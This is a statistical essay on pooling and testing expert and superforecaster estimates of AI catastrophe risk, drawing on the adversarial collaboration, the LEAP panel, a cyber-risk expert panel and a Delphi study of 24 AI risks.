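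That would be a tenfold increase, but the sceptics thought there was a 99% chance of the opposite result. For their probabilities to be consistent, that result has to lower their estimate slightly, from 0.1% to about 0.09%. For the median pair of participants, the Institute calculated that resolving one of the top cruxes would narrow the 22.7-point gap between them by about 1.2 percentage points. These figures rely on people's predictions of how they'll change their minds, which nobody has shown to be reliable, and several cruxes resolving the same way could have a larger effect.

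The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, a collapse in population and very low human wellbeing. The median date they gave for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned group. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct.

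### A number that almost nobody holds

The linear pool of the two groups' final medians, 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics, is 10.06%, which is half the concerned group's median and 84 times the sceptics'. The log-odds of the two medians are −1.39 and −6.72, which average −4.06, so the geometric mean of odds gives a pooled probability of 1.7%. That is about a twelfth of the concerned group's median and 14 times the sceptics'.

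The median of all 22 people is no better. If the two groups' answers don't overlap, it falls between the answers of the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group, and depends only on those two answers. Replacing one concerned participant with a sceptic would move the median into the sceptics' range.

The pooled figures depend on how many people from each side the organisers invite. If every participant gave their own group's median, the results would be:

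| Concerned share of the panel | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |

The Institute chose equal numbers from the two camps to make the debate fair, not because half of all informed people hold each view. The tournament's pooled estimate also depends on how the groups are weighted. The geometric mean of odds gives a 1.1% probability of AI extinction by 2100 if the two groups are weighted equally, and 0.64% if they are weighted by headcount.

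Probably few participants held a view close to 10%, so the pooled number isn't a typical opinion. Averaging would cancel the noise if each answer were a noisy estimate of one underlying value, but that seems unlikely here. One group's median was about 0.1% and the other's was 20% or more, and both were much the same after eight weeks and dozens of hours of work. Random noise is unlikely to produce that gap twice, although people may have remembered their first answers and stuck to them.

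The 10% makes most sense as one reader's own probability. Someone who thinks each group's worldview is equally likely to be right should put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, as in the Cambridge case. To reach 1.7% the same way, the reader would have to give the concerned group only an 8% chance of being right. An analyst who averages log-odds in a dispute like this one therefore sides largely with the sceptics, perhaps without meaning to.

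### One estimate or two

The case for a single number is that decisions require one. A government choosing how much to spend on AI safety implicitly assumes a particular level of risk. Given two figures, each reader may pick the one they already liked. Pooling also improved accuracy, as the median forecast on the 38 resolved questions was clearly more accurate than the typical participant's.

That record comes from questions on which individual errors partly cancel. In a dispute between two theories, the linear pool works more like a hedge, because its squared error will fall between those of the two groups whatever happens. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, the pool's error will be 0.010, compared with almost zero for the sceptics and 0.040 for the concerned group. If one does happen, the errors will be 0.81 for the pool, 0.64 for the concerned group and nearly 1 for the sceptics.

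Karger recommends running an analysis with each group's forecast and checking whether the conclusion changes, rather than settling on a number in the middle. Matt Clancy's study of whether the returns to science are good gave very different results depending on whose forecasts he used, and Karger thinks this is the most useful thing to learn from them. If a safety measure is worth its cost only when the risk exceeds 5%, the concerned group's 20% justifies it and the sceptics' 0.12% doesn't. The linear pool of the two forecasts is above 5% and the geometric mean of odds is below it, so the choice of formula would settle a question that the participants couldn't. If the measure were cheap enough to be worthwhile at a risk of 0.1%, both groups would support it and pooling would be unnecessary. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide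 an extra $10,000 among the risks, despite the eightfold gap in their estimates of extinction.

Reporting two estimates can also mislead, because it suggests a sharper division than there is. The concerned participants disagreed among themselves about which dangers were most likely, and so did the sceptics. In the tournament, the five experts with the best reciprocal scores had a lower median for extinction by 2100 than the superforecasters. Both estimates could also be far off in the same direction. When Karger and colleagues surveyed the public, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%. After the same people saw a list of unlikely events with known probabilities, their median fell to one in 30 million. Some respondents were apparently choosing the lowest probability on the list, and the Institute hasn't repeated the exercise with superforecasters or experts, who are probably less suggestible.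 But the shift is more than 13 log-odds units, six times the gap between the tournament's two groups.

It seems better to publish both estimates, with the number of people behind each and how the organisers chose them, because readers can average 0.12% and 20% to get about 10% but can't recover the two estimates from that average. Anyone who needs a single figure to act on can then combine them and state how much weight they gave each side.

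### Which tests the data allow

Group differences are much easier to detect than a single outlier, provided the analyst knows the groups in advance. In the earlier panel of 100 forecasters with 10 questions each, one person who was one unit too high raised the dispersion statistic by about 10, and the test detected this only 17% of the time. If there is instead no outlier, but 50 of the forecasters are 0.2 units higher than the other 50, each of the 100 people is only 0.1 from the average. Together they still raise the statistic by 10, so the dispersion test again has a power of 17%. A test that compares the two groups' averages has a power of 89%, because it tests one difference instead of 99 and the errors of 50 people largely cancel in each average.

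Unlike the panel tests, this comparison works even when each person answers only one question, because it estimates noise from the scatter within each group. Swamy's test would need repeated answers from each person. The tournament's medians for AI extinction by 2100 are 2.1 log-odds units apart. Suppose the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 2.7, as those of the invented forecasters A to E do. The standard error of the difference between the averages of 88 superforecasters and 29 experts is then 0.58, so a gap of 2.1 between those averages would be highly significant. Grubbs' test would detect a single participant only if their answer were about nine units from the average, which means answering more than 98% where the average is 0.6%.

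The calculation assumes independent answers, but by the end of the tournament the participants had spent months in teams. If the errors of any two members of the same group had a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error would be 1.3 and the gap would no longer be significant. The private first-stage answers are better for this test because participants gave them before any discussion. The gap in those answers was 2.5 units. They still aren't fully independent, since many superforecasters already knew one another and many experts came from the same movement.

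The same test would be uninformative for the adversarial collaboration, since the Institute recruited its participants because they disagreed. Splitting any panel into its highest and lowest answers will produce a significant difference, even if all the answers are noise around one value. The comparison is fair for the tournament because the organisers classified people by their careers and forecasting records before seeing any answers.

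Tests for lasting individual differences need several questions per person. The tournament is better suited to them than most surveys of AI risk because everyone answered the core questions about each source of risk. An analyst could run Ito's test on the log-odds of these answers. The test would probably clearly reject homogeneity, because participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. This result would be hard to interpret, though. These participants may have a habit of giving high numbers, or they may believe that the world is fragile or that AI makes the other dangers worse.

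The group medians count against the explanation that domain experts exaggerate small probabilities in general. The gap between domain experts and superforecasters is about 2.1 log-odds units for extinction by AI and 2.0 for extinction by nuclear war, but close to zero for extinction by asteroids and other causes outside human control. A general tendency to exaggerate should have produced a gap there too.

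## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Tests for lasting differences between people work best when the same people answer many questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected such answers about AI since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). About once a month, it sends the panel a survey, or wave, of five or six questions on subjects such as benchmark scores, electricity use and, in 2026, catastrophe. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and its first three waves.

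In those waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, with prizes for accuracy and well-argued explanations.

The experts who replied differ from those the Institute invited. About 28% of them had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the invitees, and 8% worked for a top AI lab, compared with 18%. The Institute reweights the answers to correct for this, which hardly changes its results. But the first three waves had no question about catastrophe, on which those ties could matter more. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, but by only 4% after that.

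### How the Institute splits the variance

On many questions, forecasters give three numbers. For example, the median expert estimated that generative AI would assist 18% of US work hours in 2030. Experts also gave a low figure that they thought the outcome had a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 25% chance of exceeding.

Murphy and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each person's three numbers. They use a beta distribution for quantities with a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit. They then combine the distributions in a linear pool, which is equivalent to choosing an expert at random and drawing an outcome from that expert's distribution.

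If expert i has weight w<sub>i</sub>, and their curve has mean m<sub>i</sub> and standard deviation s<sub>i</sub>, the variance of the pooled distribution is

$$\underbrace{\sum_i w_i s_i^2}_{\text{within forecasters}} + \underbrace{\sum_i w_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}_{\text{between forecasters}}$$

where m̄ is the weighted average of the means. Suppose one expert's curve has a mean of 10% and another's has a mean of 40%, and both have a standard deviation of 15 points. The variance within forecasters is 15² = 225. Each mean is 15 points from the average of 25%, so the variance between forecasters is also 225, and each part accounts for half of the total.

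The real figures for work hours are similar. The pooled distribution has a standard deviation of 22 points, and 53% of its variance is within forecasters. This implies that a typical expert's own distribution has a standard deviation of about 16 points, and that the experts' means have a standard deviation of about 15. Across all questions of this kind, 49% of the variance was within individual experts rather than between them, compared with 37% for the public.

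The split can reveal overconfidence before any question resolves. Whatever the outcome, the average squared error of the individual means can't be smaller than the variance between forecasters, by the same identity that links economists' errors to their disagreement. In the two-expert example, this error is 225 if the outcome is exactly 25% and larger otherwise, so the experts' stated uncertainty is adequate only at that outcome.

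When more than half of the variance is between forecasters, their stated ranges must be too narrow on average. In the public's forecasts of the share of ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide in 2030, 66% of the variance was between people, so their average squared error will be at least 1.9 times what their ranges imply. The experts are on the borderline, with 51% of the variance between people over all questions. These bounds depend on the fitted curves, which Murphy and colleagues warn are less reliable outside the range of the numbers people gave.

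### Why the split is not a homogeneity test

The variance within forecasters in the LEAP split measures how unsure each person is about the future. It differs from the noise in Swamy's homogeneity test, which is how much a person's answers vary around their usual level. Two people with the same information and the same habits would report the same wide range for 2030.

Treating that uncertainty as noise gives a misleading result. With 339 experts and a 51 to 49 split, the dispersion statistic would be about 353 (339 × 51/49). Its critical value is about 382, so the test wouldn't reject homogeneity, even though the experts' central forecasts are far apart.

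The variance between forecasters doesn't measure heterogeneity either, because forecasters with identical habits disagree when they have different information. Suppose an outcome has a variance of 1 and each forecaster sees it with private noise, also of variance 1. If everyone uses their information perfectly, each states a variance of 1/2, and their central forecasts have a variance of 1/4. A third of the total variance is then between forecasters, even though they are homogeneous.

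The split also treats each question separately. Differences between forecasters could make up 51% of the variance whether the same people give the highest forecasts on every question or the order changes completely from one question to the next. Only the first case has the lasting differences that a homogeneity test is meant to detect, and an analyst has to follow individuals across questions to tell the two apart.

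### Four professions with similar medians

Murphy and colleagues tested for differences between professions by comparing every pair of the four expert groups on 68 forecasts related to AI progress, for a total of 408 comparisons. Only 32 of them (7.8%) were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is hard to interpret because the comparisons draw on the same people, who often forecast the same quantity at several dates. Superforecasters did not differ significantly from the experts on 69% of the forecasts, but they predicted less progress on 26% and more on 4%.

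Individual comparisons had limited power, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 63 computer scientists and 60 economists. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems, of which mathematicians had solved one. Experts' answers had a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 in log-odds, judging by their quartiles. If economists centred on 60% and computer scientists on 48%, a test would detect the difference only a little more than a third of the time.

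Even with perfect power, the comparisons couldn't show that individuals are alike. If half of each profession were optimists and half pessimists, the four medians would be the same even though people within each group disagreed strongly. The answers look more like this, with a quarter of the experts giving 81% or more on the Millennium question and a quarter giving 30% or less. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the experts disagree widely and that profession doesn't explain the disagreement.

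### Whether people keep their positions

The most direct evidence on lasting differences comes from a repeated question. In the first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Institute asked again in Wave 8, in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times.

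Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups halved. 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

The answers are less stable than these figures suggest, because one point is a large distance on this scale. If the changes follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 0.9. The experts' average distribution over the levels has a standard deviation of only about 1.15, and that includes each person's own uncertainty. These two numbers roughly imply that the correlation between people's first and second answers is below 0.7. If about half the variance is between people, as on other questions, the correlation is about 0.4. The Institute doesn't report the actual correlation.

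A correlation of 0.4 would mean that people's relative positions persist to some extent but are far from fixed. That persistence wouldn't show that anyone has a general forecasting habit, because people may have kept their opinion about this one subject. Some of the movement is probably learning from nine months of news, in which case the correlation understates how consistently people would answer if nothing had changed.

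### Three readings of one question

Panellists' forecasts may differ partly because they read a question differently. The first wave described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems match or surpass the best humans in most fields. The Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but it had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality.

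Yarrow Bouchard first noticed the mistake. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguishes three questions that people could have thought they were answering:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

These questions have different answers even for a perfect reasoner. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% if it doesn't, because some panellists will judge differently. Under the Institute's squared-error scoring, her best answer to the last question is the weighted average, 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%. If the scoring used absolute errors instead, her best answer would be 20%.

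The Institute corrected the report's wording to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the question by arguing that nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress", whereas a forecast of the panel's 2030 vote can be checked against the result. Ezra Karger also argued that forecasting the panel separates the views of a stubborn individual from those of the group. titotal accepts that some questions should be scorable, but points out that a single answer can't separate a belief about AI from a belief about the panel. The proposed remedy is to ask for the probability directly and add a question about the panel. titotal also agrees that the error affects one of the 18 questions and doesn't undermine the rest of the report.

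At least one superforecaster has said he misread the question. If others did too, their misreadings will look like differences of opinion. Someone who answers 23% and someone who answers 35% are 0.59 apart in log-odds, although they may hold the same view. If half the panel read the question each way, that alone would produce a variance between people of 0.087, close to the 0.09 that the earlier power calculations used to illustrate real differences. Two other questions also asked for a percentage of panellists, so the same people could repeat the mistake, which would appear in a homogeneity test as a lasting trait.

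### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI catastrophe in Wave 9, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It defined this as a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress by 2030, but not the quartiles. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the medians without a scenario.

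| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No scenario attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The median is five times as high under rapid progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. The 5% median for 2100 lies between the medians of the superforecasters (2.13%) and the AI experts (12%) in the 2022 tournament, which used a similar definition.

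Asking for estimates by scenario helps show why experts disagree. For example, two experts might both put the risk by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. If one thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance and the other thinks it has an 80% chance, and we ignore the moderate scenario, their overall estimates will be 2.8% and 8.4%. These differ by a factor of three, even though the experts agree about how dangerous AI would be in each scenario. Without quartiles, we can't tell how much of the experts' disagreement comes from different views about the speed of progress. Those views can't explain differences much larger than fivefold among people who share the median conditional estimates.

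Bouchard argues that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, including household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. An expert who expects less progress than that has to judge the risk in a world they consider unlikely.

### Tests the panel would allow

Neither Murphy and colleagues nor the Institute's summaries of Waves 8 and 9 report a test of whether individual panellists are alike. The data would support one, since nine waves of five or six questions give about 50 questions, many with several dates. The variance test of Breitung and colleagues suits these data best because it remains valid when each person has answered only a few questions. Like Ito's test, it would need no outcomes if the analyst used each person's gap from the panel average.

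The panel could also separate two traits that were hard to tell apart in the 2022 tournament. Someone may give high estimates for AI because they expect fast progress or because they tend to give high numbers. On most LEAP questions a higher answer means faster progress, but on some it means slower progress. An example is the percentage of panellists who will say in 2030 that shallow reasoning is a serious limitation of AI. An analyst could put all the answers on a common scale, subtract the panel average and fit

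$$y_{iq} = a_i + b_i z_q + \varepsilon_{iq}$$

where z<sub>q</sub> is 1 if a higher answer to question q means faster progress and −1 if it means slower progress. A person who gives high numbers whatever the subject has a positive a<sub>i</sub>, and one who expects fast progress has a positive b<sub>i</sub>. The random-coefficient test would then check separately whether a and b vary across people.

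The test would almost certainly reject homogeneity for b, because with around 300 experts and dozens of questions, even small lasting differences would be statistically significant. Estimates of the two variances would be more useful than the test result, since they would show how much of the 51% comes from lasting traits and how much from opinions about particular questions.

The record for catastrophe is much shorter. An expert who answered for both scenarios and all three dates in Wave 9 gave six probabilities, enough to estimate how high the expert's probabilities generally are and how sensitive they are to AI progress. But the six answers rest on the same few beliefs, so they carry far less information than answers to six unrelated questions would.

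A homogeneity test would probably miss small groups of dissenters, because when each person answers few questions, the number of dissenters needed for detection grows with the square root of the panel's size (about 18 for 339 experts). It could also miss an expert who agrees with the panel on benchmarks and electricity but not on catastrophe.

Other panels could be tested too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, and they offer access to their data. An expert with 24 ratings has 276 pairs of residuals. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants usually see the group's answers between rounds, so the first round would be the best one to test.

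The Institute's automated dashboard combines forecasts from four leading models, whose estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% in September 2026, with a median of 6%. AI models would be easier to test than people because an analyst could ask each one the same question a hundred times in separate sessions, with no risk that it remembered its earlier answers. The analyst could use the repeated answers to measure the noise, which would make a homogeneity test possible even for a single question. The test would not detect mistakes that all the models share, and models trained on similar text probably share many.

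### A surprise that hit the whole panel

The Millennium question shows how large a shared surprise can be. In Wave 2, which closed in September 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2030, and the middle half of the experts gave between 10% and 50%. In November 2026, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six problems still open.

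Any forecast below 100% is too low if the event happens, so the experts' errors are informative only in their size. Assuming the proof meets the question's criteria, the median expert's squared error is 0.64. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and at least half of the experts did considerably worse than that.

A homogeneity test based on gaps from the panel average wouldn't detect any of this. In log-odds, an expert who answered 50% was 1.4 above the median and one who answered 10% was 0.8 below it, both before and after the proof.

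The same pattern appears in other questions. Experts expected the best AI system to solve 75% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. In September 2026 the outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a fourth, harder tier that the question excluded. In Wave 8, the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The medians were close, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's median.

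An analyst who scored the panel on these questions would find that the people who expected fast progress did best. That is evidence in their favour, but the three results are mostly one piece of evidence counted three times. Three questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 carry about as much information as 1.25 independent ones. The same caution applied to the Japanese companies that expected a strong yen.

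Most forecasts of AI risk lack even this much feedback. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration. They also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk.

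The surprises in mathematics could still affect the catastrophe estimates through the scenarios. If the surprises lead the experts to think rapid progress is more likely, their median estimate for 2100 should move from 5% towards 10%.

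## Small panels of AI-risk specialists

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has hundreds of members who answer dozens of questions, but many of the numbers used in risk assessments come from far fewer people. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how much AI could add to the damage from cyberattacks. They modelled nine kinds of attack, but human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, and that panel had nine members.

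### From nine experts to one distribution

The attackers in that model are a criminal group of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, encrypt their data and demand a ransom. Expected annual damage is the product of four factors: the number of such groups, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The model has ten inputs because it splits the probability of success into the steps of an attack, and the damage into ransom and recovery costs.

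Murray and colleagues chose five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two AI benchmarks. They asked experts what value each input would have if the criminals had an AI that could do a given task. Each expert therefore had to make 50 estimates, each with a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the true value lies between those two.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine answered alone, discussed their answers in an online workshop that superforecasters moderated, and then answered alone again. The procedure focuses discussion on disagreements, but nobody has to agree or change an estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full.

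The next step turns each answer into a distribution. Probabilities get a beta distribution. Quantities such as the number of attackers get a PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b, and a mean of

$$\mu = \frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

If an expert's fitted curve runs from 100 to 900 groups and peaks at the best guess of 200, its mean is 300, 50% above that guess. A computer then picks one of the nine experts at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times gives a linear pool of the nine experts' opinions about total damage.

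Multiplication makes a linear pool more sensitive to outliers. Suppose eight experts agree on the total and the ninth is three times too high on one factor. The pooled average rises by 22%. If the ninth is three times too high on all four factors, their total is 81 times the others', and the pooled average is almost ten times too high. An expert who is three times too low on one factor lowers the average by only 7%. In the actual results, more than three quarters of the simulated damage values were below the average.

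### Measuring agreement

Murray and colleagues examined whether experts were less sure of their estimates when those estimates were further from the group's, but didn't run a homogeneity test. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation, across estimates, between the width of the expert's plausible range and the distance of the best guess from the group's mean. This correlation, called "coherence to consensus", ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38.

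They read this as a sign that some experts adjust their uncertainty sensibly while others may be consistently over- or underconfident. Whether the experts really differ in this respect is a question about homogeneity. If the 50 estimates were independent, a range from 0.08 to 0.8 would be much wider than chance would produce. But the five estimates for one input are closely related. If the 50 together carry only as much information as ten independent estimates, nine experts with the same true correlation of about 0.38 would typically show a range this wide by chance.

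The measure also favors experts who defer to the others. An expert who is rightly confident about something the others don't know will give a narrow range and a best guess far from theirs, and so get a low score. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since all the experts might be far from the truth.

### Mistake, misreading or dissent

Murray and colleagues report two odd answers. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline, which is the estimate for a world in which criminals get no useful help from AI. Another expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks, although a harder task implies a more capable AI.

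An answer like these can come from a mistake, from a different reading of the question, or from real dissent. (An expert might also shade an answer on purpose, as the Japanese exporters may have done.) All three explanations fit the answer below the baseline:

- The expert may have overlooked the baseline, which is what Murray and colleagues suspect.
- The expert may have read the question differently, for example by counting only the groups that would adopt AI.
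- The expert may have thought that the baseline was too high. Murray and colleagues concede that public data on attacks are sparse and that sources disagree widely.

Dissent is more plausible than it looks. In some of the other models, AI systems playing the part of experts also gave values below the baseline, on the grounds that current AI tools can mislead attackers and slow them down.

The expert who gave five identical estimates may have stopped paying attention, or may have thought that the benchmark has no bearing on the input, in which case the estimates should be identical. Many experts in the workshop found it hard to use a coding benchmark to estimate the chance that a victim pays. Some argued that payment depends on company policy and professional negotiators, and that an AI that is excellent at hacking needn't be good at negotiating.

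A homogeneity test can't separate these three explanations, because it uses only the estimates and all three can produce the same estimate. A dispersion test also misses a moderate outlier in a panel of ten about half the time. Finding the right explanation requires asking the expert, and the order of the questions matters.

The easiest step is to show the expert their answer beside the baseline and their answers to related questions, and ask whether they meant it. Someone who made a mistake will usually correct it at once. If the answer stands, the organisers can ask the expert to restate the question in their own words, or to answer two explicit versions of it. If the gap between their answer and the others' disappears once everyone answers the same version, it came from a misreading. An expert who has understood the question and still gives the unusual number is a dissenter, and should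 be able to name the fact or argument the number depends on. It also helps to ask the expert what the others probably said, as Budnitz and colleagues recommend.

The organisers should do all this before telling the expert how far they are from the group, since knowing the gap would encourage the expert to move towards the group. They should also check some people whose answers are unremarkable, because someone can misread the question and still land near the average. If the organisers check only outliers, every correction will probably move an answer towards the middle, and the panel will appear to agree more than it does.

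### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study of 24 AI risks had many more participants, but they rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 experts. The average expert rated about eight risks, which gives 28 pairs of residuals for a test of lasting differences, compared with 276 if they had rated all 24.

In September 2025, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. In October and again in November, the experts saw histograms of everyone's answers with anonymous written reasons, and could revise their own answers. Saeri and colleagues don't report how far the answers moved between rounds, but their published data should allow an analyst to work it out.

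The later questionnaires came with each person's earlier answers filled in, so someone in a hurry would have kept them, and an unchanged answer may not have been reconsidered. Also, 58 of the 272 experts didn't finish all three rounds. If those who left were the ones who disagreed with the histograms, agreement would have risen even if nobody changed their mind.

The top level of harm, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. Experts put its probability at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carry on as they are. It stayed above 10% for five risks if they take cost-effective precautions, and above 5% for all 24. These are the four highest risks:

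| Risk | Experts | Business as usual | 95% interval | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The percentages are averages (linear pools), and a minority of very worried experts may account for much of them. The intervals imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 20 to 30 percentage points. With an average of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, that is possible only if the answers are very skewed. If they follow a beta distribution, the median would be roughly 10%. Using medians instead of averages could therefore shorten the list of 18 considerably. Saeri and colleagues note that experts differed most about the probability of catastrophe.

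Misreadings may have affected the whole panel. One expert asked whether harm meant all the harm an AI system does, or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. The distinction matters a great deal when, for example, a hospital replaces a biased formula with a slightly less biased AI. Saeri and colleagues left the question on the welfare of AI systems out of their charts because experts hadn't interpreted it consistently. The threshold also combines very different events, so a 21% chance of losing $100 billion or a million lives doesn't contradict the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030 that kills a tenth of humanity.

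The 24 figures can't be added together either. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining them because the categories overlap and the risks aren't independent. If 18 risks of 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all described the same few scenarios, the chance could be close to 21.5%, the figure for the highest single risk.

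### Agreement by selection

Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more worried than experts in general. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through other participants, 163 completed the survey. The other 109 respondents apparently came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Restricting respondents to their own specialities may have added to the effect, because those who study a danger may worry about it most.

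The intervals in the table don't allow for this. They show how much the average would vary if the researchers drew another panel in the same way, and that panel would have the same tilt.

A homogeneity test doesn't detect selection bias, and selection can even make a panel more likely to pass. Suppose that specialists' usual log-odds vary around their profession's average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that nine of them answer 10 questions each, with noise of standard deviation 1. If the nine are chosen at random, the dispersion test rejects homogeneity about 80% of the time. If only the more worried half of the profession volunteers, the standard deviation between people falls to 0.3, and the test rejects about 40% of the time. The pooled log-odds also rise by 0.4, which turns an estimate of 10% into 14%. Recruiting more such volunteers would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't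 move it back towards 10%.

A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders is an example of a strongly selected panel. The 59 respondents, who were due to attend a meeting in the field, gave their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, and half of the answers were between 14% and 50%. The lowest answer was 5%, about 40 times the sceptics' median in the adversarial collaboration, though the collaboration's question was about AI alone.

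The answers have a standard deviation of about 1.3 on the log-odds scale, which is less than their wide range might suggest. Each person gave only one answer, so the analyst has to assume how much a person's answers to equivalent questions vary. If they typically vary by a factor of about three in odds, a dispersion test would not reject homogeneity. Some of the spread comes from different readings of the question, since some respondents didn't use "disempowerment" for a future in which AI is in charge but human values survive. The survey can't be compared directly with the Delphi study, which asked about lesser harms over five years.

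A critic objected that the organisers had invited like-minded people and given them memos arguing for particular priorities. The organisers replied that many participants had probably answered before reading the memos. Even if that is right, the reply addresses only the complaint about the memos, and the invitations had already determined most of the result.

The most extreme selection is a panel whose members are all the same AI model. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and used these simulated panels to estimate the effect of AI in the other eight attack models. In the ransomware model, which had both kinds of panel, the simulated experts varied less than the human ones. Their probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk they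 implied was in places less than a tenth of the human panel's. At least one of the panels must be badly wrong, and the simulated experts' closer agreement is not evidence that the human panel is the wrong one.

However, selection doesn't necessarily make a pooled estimate too high. People who know more about a danger may worry more because the danger is real, in which case the volunteers are the better guide. An analyst who wants to correct for selection needs to know why people volunteered. It would help to put a single question to a random sample of the people who declined and compare their answers with the panel's.

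### Agreement by discussion

Discussion can also make forecasters more alike, and its effect on a homogeneity test depends on what they change. The five forecasters with 20 questions each had a dispersion statistic of 14.8, which led to a rejection. If each learns from the others that they tend to be too high or too low, and corrects half of their usual gap, the statistic falls to 3.7, far below the critical value of 9.49. If everyone instead moves halfway to the group's average on every question, the scatter in their answers shrinks as much as the gaps do, and Ito's test gives exactly the same result as before.

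In both cases the group's average does not change. If all five began one log-odds unit too high, their average is still one unit too high, and in the first case the panel now passes the test. Discussion in a workshop may even create a shared error by drawing everyone's attention to the same examples. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that experts may overrate a recent, prominent failure or a widely discussed theoretical risk.

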